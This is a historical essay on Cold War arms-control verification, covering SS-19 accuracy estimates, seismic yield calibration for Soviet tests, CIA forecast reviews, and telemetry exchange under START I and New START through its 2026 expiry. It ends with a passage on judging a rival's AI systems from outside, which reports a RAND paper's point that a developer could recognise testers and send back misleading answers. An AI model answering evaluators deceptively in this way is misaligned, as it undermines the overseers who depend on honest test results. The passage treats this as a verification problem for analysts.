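In the SS-25 dispute, the two governments disagreed about the weight of two missiles, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell which was right. Over the next two decades, better evidence appeared on other disputed quantities: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the strength of their silos, the pace at which the Soviet Union replaced its weapons, and the yield of its nuclear tests. The American agencies corrected one of their own estimates in 1985.

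### The SS-19 becomes less dangerous

The improved SS-19 was one of two missiles that had alarmed American planners since the tests of October 1977. In July 1985 the journalist Michael Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the latest National Intelligence Estimate no longer rated it accurate enough to threaten American silos in a first strike. A Pentagon official told him that the CIA had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by "better than a third", to about 400 m. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the old figure and dissented in a footnote, although the agencies generally worked from the same observations of Soviet tests.

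Published accounts of the change give different figures.

| Source | Old CEP | New CEP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, citing Gordon's magazine | 1,000 feet (305 m) | 1,300 feet (396 m) | 30 percent |
| Gordon's Pentagon official | Not stated | About 400 m | More than a third |
| John Prados, a historian of the estimates, cited by Podvig | 0.12 nautical miles (222 m) | 0.21 nautical miles (389 m) | 75 percent |

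The sources agree almost exactly on the new figure but differ on the old one. After the 1977 tests the agencies had put the CEP at 220 to 280 m. Prados started from the bottom of that range. Starting from the top would give an increase of about 40 percent, which fits the Pentagon official's description. The 1,000-foot figure is probably rounded and is close to the 300 m that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published for both the SS-18 and the SS-19.

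In the formula for one warhead against one silo, a change in accuracy from 250 to 400 m cuts the chance of destroying the silo from 63 to 32 percent. "Even two gives you low confidence of killing a silo," the official told Gordon. Three warheads per silo would raise the chance to 69 percent and four to 79 percent, but the 360 SS-19s carried 2,160 warheads, only enough for two on each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos.

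Officials told the New York Times that the political effect was small because the SS-18 still looked accurate enough and because its 3,080 warheads were enough to aim three at each silo. One arms control specialist in the administration thought the new SS-19 figure could support the administration's plan to put the MX in fixed silos, which critics had called too vulnerable.

The agencies also differed somewhat over the SS-18. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985), the published part of that year's estimate, put the chance that two SS-18 warheads would destroy a silo at about 70 percent in one view and 80 to 85 percent in another. Both figures were lower than the roughly 90 percent the agencies had forecast three years earlier for the mid-1980s.

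### Measuring a nuclear test from abroad

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests was also about calibration. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, but both governments said they would respect the limit. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away. They relied on body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior as sound travels through air. The strength of these waves gives the body-wave magnitude, *m_b*, which increases with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

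*m_b = a + b log Y*

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock around the explosion and beneath it. Americans had worked them out from their own tests in Nevada, where volcanic activity has been fairly recent and the rock absorbs much of a body wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near the city of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, stable rock that transmits the waves much better. Seismologists' formulas for the two sites are:

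Nevada: *m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y*

Kazakhstan: *m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y*

Suppose that distant stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. The Nevada formula gives

*log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57*, or about 370 kilotons

and the Kazakhstan formula gives

*log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07*, or about 117 kilotons.

The same signal therefore indicates either a gross violation or a lawful test, depending on which rock the analyst assumes.

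Early American estimates used the Nevada formula without correction, and according to the Federation of American Scientists they put some Soviet tests as high as 400 kilotons. The Kazakhstan formula gives about 127 kilotons for the same signal. Between 1977 and 1978 the government introduced a correction for Soviet geology, 20 percent according to the federation, and later reportedly raised it to 30. Many seismologists wanted 35 to 45. These percentages make sense only as hundredths of a magnitude unit, since a magnitude 40 percent higher than 6 would exceed that of almost any earthquake. At 150 kilotons the two formulas differ by 0.40 magnitude units, which is in the middle of the seismologists' range.

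The table shows how a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have looked with each correction, if the Kazakhstan formula is right.

| Correction to the magnitude | Yield on the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

A test at the legal limit would have looked like a violation under every correction the US government had adopted by 1984. In January 1984 the Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with a "likely violation" but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. It relied largely on a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) study that compared the 40 largest American and Soviet tests between 1976 and 1981, using the correction of 0.3. The study estimated that nine Soviet tests exceeded the limit, including two between 200 and 250 kilotons and one just over 300.

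Raising the correction to 0.4 lowers each of these yields by about a quarter. Six of the nine then fall to the limit or below it, two are between 150 and 190 kilotons, and the largest is about 225. So geology explains most of the apparent violations, but perhaps not all. The uncertainty in a single reading could account for much of the rest, because an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. The treaty's common understanding also excused a few minor breaches a year.

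Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who had been on the American negotiating team, and Jack Evernden of the U.S. Geological Survey checked the body waves against surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and depend much less on local rock. They concluded that several Soviet tests had come close to 150 kilotons but none had exceeded it. Mike Nordyke, who directed the verification program at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also saw "no hard evidence" of violations.

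A Defense Department chart seemed to show that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had doubled in yield between 1978 and 1979, soon after the Americans changed their formula. Senator Jesse Helms and other critics of the Soviet Union inferred that the Soviets had discovered the change and raised their yields to take advantage of it. Sykes and Evernden drew a fuller chart, in which the yields rose in at least three steps from 1976 to 1979. They suggested that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where it had held them before the treaty, and was increasing the yields carefully to see how badly the ground shook in Semipalatinsk. Neither side had direct evidence of the motive, but a gradual increase that began in 1976 is hard to explain as a reaction to a later change in the formula.

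### The joint experiment of 1988

The treaty required each side to help calibrate the scale by giving the other the yield, depth and location of two past tests in each distinct part of its test sites, but only once the treaty was in force. The United States would not ratify it without stronger verification, and in 1983 asked for its own scientists to measure any test above 75 kilotons. The Soviet government replied that ratification should come first, and the Americans had no calibration data while the dispute lasted.

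The American position had some merit, because if the Soviet Union understated the yields of the calibration tests, every later test would look smaller than it was. Measuring an explosion at the site would avoid that problem, and in 1988 the two governments agreed to let each other do so once, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

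Scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, since a larger explosion drives the shock outward faster. This method did not depend on how well the Earth transmits seismic waves. Seismic stations abroad recorded the same explosions, so the scientists could compare the seismic magnitude of each explosion with a yield they had measured independently.

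The two sides had planned explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons. A later seismic estimate, using a scale suited to stable rock, put the one in Kazakhstan at 112 kilotons. The Kazakhstan formula gives a test of that size a magnitude of about 6.0. The uncorrected Nevada formula would have converted that magnitude to more than 350 kilotons, which the American instruments beside the bomb would have shown to be wrong.

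One explosion gives only one point on the curve relating magnitude to yield, and even within the Kazakhstan site, tests of equal yield in different areas produce slightly different magnitudes. But in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some earlier tests. Seismologists who had worked out a scale from explosions elsewhere, adjusting for geology, found that it hardly changed when they added the Soviet figures. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, a 2020 reanalysis, reports that its scale fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. Moscow could have falsified one yield, but it would have struggled to make a long series of false yields match both the magnitudes recorded abroad and a scale foreigners had worked out independently.

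The governments added a new verification protocol to the treaty. On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved ratification, ending what van der Vink and Paine describe as a debate of nearly a decade.

### The CIA reviews its forecasts

In April 1989 the CIA compared its annual forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces with the forces the Soviet Union had built. Garthoff's documentary volume reprints the summary. The forecasts had been accurate about the number of missile launchers and bombers in the 1970s. The reviewers credited this to the SALT ceilings, which left analysts less to guess because Soviet leaders mostly stayed within them.

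The high and low forecasts of total warheads made from 1970 to 1977 also bracketed the true number, but the reviewers called the success in the mid-1970s fortuitous. Analysts had assumed that submarine missiles carried about half as many warheads as they actually did, and had expected new missiles with MIRVs to arrive much faster than they did. The two mistakes roughly canceled out, so checking only the total would not have revealed them.

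The agencies were least accurate about the pace of Soviet modernization. In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced fewer than 60 percent. Every estimate from 1974 through 1986 overstated the pace, even in the versions that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. In 1985 the agencies forecast that new missiles would replace virtually the whole ICBM force within a decade. When the reviewers wrote, more than a third of that period had passed and only about 10 percent of the force was new.

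They also examined 17 weapons whose first deployment the agencies had forecast since 1970. The agencies' forecasts were right for six, too early for ten and too late for one. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, at least ten of the 11 misses would have been too early only about once in 170 times, so chance is a poor explanation.

The reviewers said the predicted dates were too early because analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some Soviet programs had run into serious technical trouble, and the Soviet Union had slowed others to stay within arms control limits. Analysts had also used the rapid buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, and the Soviet Union never matched that pace again.

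The agencies could have noticed the pattern sooner. Analysts usually compared each forecast with the previous year's, which can hide a trend, the reviewers explained, because each new forecast needs only a small adjustment. The reviewers recommended comparing the latest forecast with every one made over the previous ten years and publishing the results annually. They also wanted the high and low forecasts to represent specific events, such as an economic crisis, instead of vague levels of effort.

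The volume also contains an earlier review, from February 1976, which found that the agencies had expected high Soviet accuracy too soon but had underestimated the missiles' throw-weight and number of warheads. The reviewers added that this was true only if the current accuracy estimates were correct. But within two years, after Team B and the tests of October 1977, the agencies had credited the Soviet missiles with much better accuracy and had again moved up the date when they expected Minuteman to be in danger.

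### The Kataev papers

Soviet records of missile accuracy became available to historians only after the Cold War. Podvig's 2008 study drew them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser, which are now at Stanford University. The records include a chart of where individual warheads landed relative to their targets in tests of the improved SS-17. The CEP in these tests was about 400 m, and the improved SS-18 and SS-19 performed similarly.

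| Quantity | American estimate | Soviet record |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first missiles with MIRVs | 470 m in 1974, about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the improved versions | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Strength of silos | 5,000 pounds per square inch, in some cases 15,000–25,000 | At most 1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

The top row shows that Team B's accuracy panel was wrong to judge the new missiles more accurate than 470 m. That figure already overstated their accuracy, and the later estimate of 400 m was further off. At 700 m, a warhead from one of these missiles had about one chance in eight of destroying a Minuteman silo. The Senate committee had found the panel's exchanges with government analysts constructive, but those exchanges could not show which side was closer to the truth.

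In the 1985 dispute over the SS-19, the CIA's revised CEP of about 400 m fell inside the range in the Soviet records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's did not. But the agencies did not correct their estimate for the SS-18. The Soviet figure for the improved SS-18 was 370 m, hardly better than the SS-19's. With that CEP, the half-megaton yield in Kataev's papers and 85 percent reliability, the simple model gives two SS-18 warheads slightly less than a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo, well below the 70 to 85 percent in the 1985 estimate. Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 m entered service only at the end of the decade, after the leadership approved their development in 1983.

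**Silo strength.** In 1979 only 334 of the 1,398 Soviet silos were in the strongest grade, able to withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and 520 could withstand no more than 30. By 1985 the strongest group had grown only to 424. The 1985 estimate correctly reported no sign of a program to make the silos significantly harder.

Overestimating the silos' strength made the Soviet force seem better able to survive an attack. Close to an explosion, the pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a warhead can destroy a silo rated at 1,500 pounds per square inch from about one and a half times as far away as one rated at 5,000. If an American warhead had a 50 percent chance of destroying the stronger silo, it would have a nearly 80 percent chance of destroying the weaker one. This error affected the comparisons of what each side would have left after a first strike, on which Nitze's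 argument depended.

The American figures in this row are less certain than the others. Podvig took them from researchers who had inferred them from the vulnerability ratings in a NATO list of targets, so they may not match what the intelligence agencies assumed in the 1970s.

**Warheads.** The 1981 and 1982 forecast of about 10,000 ICBM warheads assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the SALT II limits, but the Soviet force grew largely within them. Kataev's papers show that, before the treaty froze the number of warheads on existing missiles, Soviet designers had considered putting as many as 38 on an SS-18 and 18 on an SS-19. Podvig thinks they may have dropped the idea because it was impractical. If the treaty stopped them instead, the forecast was less wrong than it looks. Still, the agencies had expected much faster growth than the Soviet Union planned. The deployments in Podvig's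 tables add up to about 6,500 warheads in 1988, which matches the low end of the forecasts made from 1975 to 1979 (6,500 to 9,000).

### How far the Soviet records can be trusted

Soviet engineers recorded accuracy as a "maximum error" instead of a CEP. The maximum error is about 2.3 times as large and contains roughly 97 percent of the shots, so Podvig divided it by 2.3 to get the figures in the table. A CEP of 350 to 430 m therefore corresponds to a maximum error of about 800 to 1,000 m. These round numbers may be planners' working values rather than exact measurements, though the chart of the SS-17 tests supports them.

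The tests also covered only the shorter route to Kamchatka. Podvig could not convert the results to the full distance because the flight details are not available. The correction would probably have made the missiles look less accurate, which would strengthen his case. His attack model leaves out fratricide, which would also have helped the silos survive. But he notes that such simple models tend to underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

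With these assumptions, Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union by 1991 had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American agencies had credited it with a decade earlier. He concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist. The argument for the window required Soviet missiles to be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force by the early 1980s, and on these figures they could not. A defender of the estimates could still answer that the agencies were right that Soviet missiles were getting better at destroying silos. The chance that one warhead would destroy a silo rose from about one in eight for the first missiles with MIRVs to about one in three for the improved ones, and American planners had to allow for further improvements.

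Podvig also argues from the records that the missiles were meant for retaliation, not a first strike. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought so fiercely over nuclear strategy that they called the dispute the "small civil war". The side that wanted missiles able to survive an attack and retaliate won. Engineers designed the new missiles to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on the silo. The Soviet Union also tested a warhead that steered itself to its target, which would have made its missiles far better at destroying silos. It shelved the project in 1980, resumed it in 1984 and never deployed the weapon. Podvig considers the cancellation hard to explain if Moscow wanted a first strike.

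This is good evidence that survival had priority, but missiles that could launch after an attack could also have been used in a first strike. Kataev worked for the official who oversaw the defense industry, so his papers document what the Soviet Union built better than how the General Staff meant to use it. On intended use, the papers are consistent with the interviews with Danilevich and other Soviet officers, who also denied seeking a first strike.

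### Why some errors lasted

| Error | How long it lasted | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy bombers | About 3 years | U-2 photographs of factories |
| Number of early ICBMs | About 4 years | Satellite photographs |
| Accuracy of the SS-19 | About 7 years | A new reading of flight tests |
| Yield of nuclear tests | More than 10 years | Seismologists' research, then a measurement on site |
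| Pace of modernization | At least 12 years | The CIA's own review |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 | Into the 1990s or later | Soviet records |

The errors that American agencies corrected quickly were about things their sensors could eventually observe. For example, they had estimated the maximum range of the SS-N-8, a submarine-launched missile, at 3,500 nautical miles. In late 1972 the Soviet Union fired one 4,200 nautical miles, which settled the argument more than a year before the missile entered service. Analysts had misjudged how full its tanks were on earlier tests, but they didn't need to find that mistake to see that the estimate was wrong.

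The Soviet Union did not announce its aim points, so no ordinary test could refute the accuracy estimates in that way. More flights gave analysts more impacts to study, but the estimates still depended on the same assumptions. Errors in the forecasts of modernization became visible only after several years, by which time the agencies had issued new forecasts.

Seismologists had shown by the early 1970s that Nevada and Kazakhstan needed different scales for estimating yield, so a lack of evidence does not explain the yield dispute. The U.S. government adopted the correction in stages and formally charged the Soviet Union with a violation before it had finished. It trusted the Nevada scale because Americans had measured those explosions themselves. Agencies also had little reason to hurry, since too small a correction made the Soviet Union look worse, while too large a correction might have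 excused a real violation.

No joint experiment checked the estimates of the SS-18's accuracy. Soviet and American scientists could agree on the size of an explosion at the same test site, but neither government ever proposed showing the other where its warheads were supposed to land. In 2008, Podvig published the chart that could have settled the dispute over accuracy, but the last of the missiles it described had left service about 14 years earlier.

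## 1987 to 2026: The treaties that required telemetry exchange, and their end

In START I, which President George Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, each country agreed to give the other a recording of nearly everything its missiles broadcast during flight tests.

START I limited each side to 3,600 tonnes of total missile throw-weight and 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules, which credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads. To check these limits, each government needed to know how much the other's missiles could lift and how many reentry vehicles they released in tests, and telemetry was a main source of both kinds of information.

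### Why Moscow agreed

SALT II had banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and in the 1980s the two governments could not agree on who should name the channels needed for verification. In Washington in December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan declared that START should ban all telemetry encryption and give each side full access to the telemetry broadcast during the other's tests.

At the same meeting they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and let each side inspect the other's bases. American inspectors then spent years living beside the factory at Votkinsk that built the SS-25. START I went further, with twelve forms of inspection and more than 80 kinds of notification, according to a closing statement in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. Inspectors could examine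 a missile of each type and compare it with the declared data, so encrypting data on its weight protected much less.

The Soviet leadership had also changed. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the military burden on the economy and was readier than Brezhnev to give up secrecy for an agreement. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped a long-standing Soviet demand that tied START to American concessions on missile defense, according to the US State Department's history of the talks. A month later Shevardnadze admitted that the Abalakova radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

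In return, the United States had to give Moscow its own tapes. These probably added only modestly to what Moscow knew, since Soviet ships had recorded American tests for years. The American promise not to start encrypting mattered more, because in 1986 Reagan had told the Pentagon to keep that option open. There is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed their reasons for agreeing, but the inspections were probably the most important, since they removed much of the secrecy that encryption had protected.

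### Broadcasting everything

Article IX of the *START Treaty* (US State Department text), which covers concealment in general, kept the phrase "impede verification" but dropped the word "deliberate", so an accuser no longer had to prove a motive. The article explicitly applied to test ranges, where the Americans had noticed more concealment in 1974, and exempted environmental shelters, which the Soviets had complained about at Minuteman silos.

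Article X of START I required a country testing an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. The country could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule. The ban on jamming addressed another old charge. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* had accused the Soviet Union of jamming the American satellites that listened to its tests. The ban on capsules closed a gap in the wording of SALT II.

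A tester that scrambled a signal broke the treaty unless an exception applied, and nobody had to show that the hidden channel mattered. The CIA had wanted a rule of this kind in 1978.

The country testing a missile still chose what to measure. It could have left out a measurement it didn't want to share, but its own engineers would have lost the data too, so this would have hurt its testing much more than encryption.

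### Tapes and a key

After each flight, the testing country had to deliver tapes of all the telemetry it had broadcast. The *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, in the FAS archive, gives the deadline as 65 days, which the treaty's commission had extended from 50. The receiving country could complain if a tape was incomplete or too poor to process, and the testing country then had 30 days to explain or send a new copy. The two governments demonstrated their playback machines to each other in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993, and agreed to supply and install them.

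The tapes made up for listening posts the Americans had lost. Soviet ground stations recorded a missile from the pad onward, so a tape included the first-stage burn that Kabkan had only partly captured. A declassified NRO memorandum, written as the talks neared their end, argued for the exchange partly as protection against "future changes in the collection environment" and rising costs.

The United States wanted Soviet signals to stay as strong as they were, but this was harder to write into a treaty. According to the NRO's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), officials in November 1990 were looking for an alternative to simply asking the Soviets to keep their "current practices", and considered defining the signal themselves. But specifying a minimum power level would have hinted at how faint a signal American satellites could detect, a risk that exchanging tapes of the telemetry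 did not carry.

A tester could in principle doctor a tape, so the broadcast still mattered. The receiving side could check the tape against its own recording of the broadcast, even a partial one.

The tapes came with "interpretive data", which supplied the key and the calibration that Brandwein's analysts had spent years working out for themselves. The tester explained how it had arranged and encoded the signal. It also had to name certain channels and give the factors for converting them into physical units, but only those needed to determine

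- the acceleration of each stage and of the bus
- the times at which they separated
- the times at which the bus received commands to release reentry vehicles, and released them.

This ended the deadlock over who should name the channels, because the tester named them and the listener did not have to reveal which ones it had already identified. The Soviet Union also kept some of what it had wanted to protect in 1979. It transmitted its guidance data unencrypted, but it did not have to identify the guidance channels or supply their scales.

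The tester also calculated an acceleration profile for the whole flight, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. For the hypothetical second stage used earlier, errors of that size would put the ratio of burnout weight to propellant between 0.395 and 0.405, whereas misreading an intercepted trace by 5 percent had given 0.37 or 0.43. Analysts could convert the ratio into tonnes using the missile's declared weights, which inspectors could check.

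The profile was less useful for counting warheads. In the earlier bus example, releasing one reentry vehicle raised the acceleration by only 0.04 meters per second squared, less than the permitted error. Analysts would have needed the original accelerometer channel or the release times, both of which the tester had to identify.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* covers the unlikely case of a flight with no relevant measurements. The tester would still have to provide a profile, based on its engineers' estimates.

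### The exceptions

Each side could use capsules or encryption on up to eleven flights a year, and a flight that used both counted twice. Neither side could use them to hide how the stages or the bus had performed.

Capsules were allowed to hold only measurements from a reentry vehicle during the radio blackout, when nobody could receive a broadcast. If the tester recovered the capsule, it had to hand over a copy of the tape. Where possible, it also had to broadcast the measurements from before and after the blackout so that the other side could check that the tape was authentic. The American Minuteman II, however, was allowed to store reentry data for the whole flight because redesigning the old missile would have been difficult and expensive.

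Countries could encrypt telemetry from retired types of missile and from two flights a year of one type still in service. They could encrypt only the data from the front section, after it had separated from the bus or last stage. A country could not switch the in-service exemption to another type until it had retired the first. Otherwise, it could have moved the exemption to whichever new missile it most wanted to hide.

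The tester also could not send data about the stages or bus through a transmitter on a reentry vehicle. Otherwise it could have evaded the other rules by moving the most important measurements into the part of the signal that it was allowed to encrypt and did not have to explain.

Both governments said that in late November 1991, 120 days after signing, they would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The treaty took effect in December 1994, with Russia as the main successor to the Soviet Union. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* found no precedent for such transparency between recent adversaries. The public saw little of the exchanged telemetry because the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred each side from publishing the other's tapes.

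### The SS-25, with figures

START I required both countries to declare the throw-weight of every missile type. The Soviet Union declared 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, an increase of 67 percent. The Americans had estimated an increase of 50 percent in 1986, and SALT II had allowed only 5 percent. The two treaties defined throw-weight differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap, so the Americans had been right that the SS-25 was a new type.

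START I also set looser thresholds for counting a missile as a new type, such as a 10 percent change in launch-weight. An increase in throw-weight counted only if it was at least 21 percent and the length of the first stage also changed. A breach of that size would have been much easier to establish than a breach of SALT II's 5 percent rule.

### New START and five launches a year

START I expired in December 2009 while its replacement was still under negotiation. Telemetry was one reason for the delay, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Russia was developing new missiles and the United States was not, so Russian negotiators argued that a full exchange would mostly inform the Americans. Several senators were pressing President Barack Obama's administration to keep the old rules.

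Russia also objected to American missile defenses. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said that if the Americans wanted data on Russia's offensive missiles, they should provide data on their defenses. The complaint had some technical basis, because recordings of how a new missile burns, maneuvers and releases its payload could help engineers design an interceptor to stop it.

The Americans could give way because New START, which Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, did not limit throw-weight and no longer credited each missile type with a fixed number of warheads. Instead, the two sides declared how many warheads their missiles actually carried, and inspectors checked a sample. An official summary in the FAS archive therefore describes the telemetry exchange as a measure "for increased transparency".

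| | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Banned if it impeded verification | Banned, except for some reentry data | Banned only on launches a side might offer for exchange |
| Capsules and narrow beams | Disputed | Banned, except for capsules during the blackout | Allowed on all other launches |
| Tapes | None | Every flight test | An equal number from each side, at most five launches a year |
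| Identifying the channels | Nobody agreed to do it | The tester | The tester, for the exchanged launches |
| Limits that telemetry helped to check | Launch-weight, throw-weight, warheads | Throw-weight, warheads per missile type | None directly |

The testing country chose which launches to share data from. The treaty's telemetry annex, posted on a US Defense Department website, required it to announce the radio frequencies before any launch whose data it might offer, and barred it from encrypting that data. It could hide the data its other tests produced.

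Each year a joint commission set the number of launches for which the two sides would share telemetry. In February 2012 the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number for 2011 launches at one, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The site predicted that Russia would share data from an aging missile and withhold data from tests of its new ones, which it had good reason to do under the treaty.

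### The Senate debate of 2010

Critics compared New START's telemetry rules with those of START I. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quoted the State Department's 1991 summary of the earlier treaty, which required tapes, interpretive data and acceleration profiles for every test flight. Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, thought the inspections now meant to count warheads could not do so reliably. Ten warhead inspections a year, he said, would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force.

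The strength of Bond's objection depends on how much cheating one fears. Suppose inspectors pick missiles at random and the Russians cannot alter a missile before the inspectors reach it. If a quarter of the missiles carried too many warheads, ten inspections would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If one in twenty did, the chance would be only 40 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the traditional American standard as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that standard the inspections were reasonably good.

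The critics had a stronger argument about intelligence. Analysts would learn less about new Russian missiles, whether or not the treaty limited the properties they were measuring. Harold Brown had drawn the same distinction between intelligence and verification in 1979.

Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center, replied that rejecting the treaty would not improve verification and would weaken the legal protection that had covered monitoring satellites since 1972. His point about telemetry was hard to answer, because START I had already lapsed and Russia would not have to provide any tapes without a new treaty. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

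### Suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, nearly a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He accused the West of asking to inspect Russia's long-range bomber bases while helping Ukraine attack them.

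Russia stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required but said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated in stages. On 1 June 2023 it announced that it would no longer give Russia telemetry from American tests, ending the exchange that had begun under START I.

Russia also said it would keep to a separate 1988 agreement that requires each country to tell the other at least a day before it launches an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to identify the launch and impact areas. Senator Glenn had wanted this kind of advance notice in 1979, but the agreement does not require the testing country to leave its telemetry readable.

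New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections or telemetry. No treaty now stops either country from encrypting every channel on every test, and no agreement still protects the satellites and radars each uses to watch the other's long-range missiles. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) observes that both countries again rely largely on their own intelligence to judge each other's missiles.

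Each government blames the other. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the state-owned agency behind Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Washington wanted to be free to use its "breakaway" nuclear capability, probably meaning the stored warheads it could put back on its missiles. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The newspaper's source said in August that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything more.

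By 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was calling for urgent talks and describing the situation as "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026). He also said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. France had announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. China says it is too early for it to join talks because its arsenal is much smaller.

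Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a "peace declaration". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

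## 2023 to 2026: Judging a rival's AI systems from restricted signals

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence, and each has to judge the other's systems largely from outside. In the fall of 2026, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. These comparisons are about large AI models, which are programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data, which takes thousands of specialized chips and often several months.

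### What an outsider can see

The closest equivalent of telemetry in AI is a developer's internal records, which include training logs, full test results and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Outsiders rarely get these records, but they can study other evidence.

| What an outsider can study | What it shows | Nearest Cold War counterpart | What it leaves out |
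|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a public product | Performance on any task the outsider sets | None, since nobody could fire a rival's missile | Models the developer has not released |
| Published weights | The model's size, and its behavior with or without safeguards | The SS-6 at the Paris Air Show | How the developer trained it |
| Published test scores | What the developer claims, on tasks it chose | Declared throw-weights | Tests it did not report |
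| Chips, buildings and electricity | The most computing the developer could have done | Factories and silos | What the computers are doing |
| Leaks and accounts by staff | Plans and internal results | Penkovsky's material | Whatever the source did not know |

Anyone with an account can give a public model a task and check its answer against a known correct one. American missile analysts could not check accuracy this way because they never knew the Soviet missiles' aim points.

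In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain what such checks miss. A government could run a private model for disinformation or cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognize the tester from the questions or the network address and send back misleading answers, though they think recognizing a test could be difficult. The answers also don't show how the developer trained the model.

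Published weights are better still, because an outsider can run the model privately and the developer cannot replace it with a weaker one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the weights secret. This partly reverses the Cold War pattern of American openness and Soviet secrecy. But a published model shows only a minimum for what its developer can build, since the developer may have a better one it has not released.

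Data centers resemble missile silos in that they are large, stay in one place and need a visible supply of electricity. Suppose that a site draws 100 megawatts and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site then has room for about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computing available for training a model is

*C = N × 10¹⁵ × u × t*

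where *N* is the number of chips, *u* the fraction of full speed they reach and *t* the time in seconds. With *u* at 0.35 and 90 days of training, *C* is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

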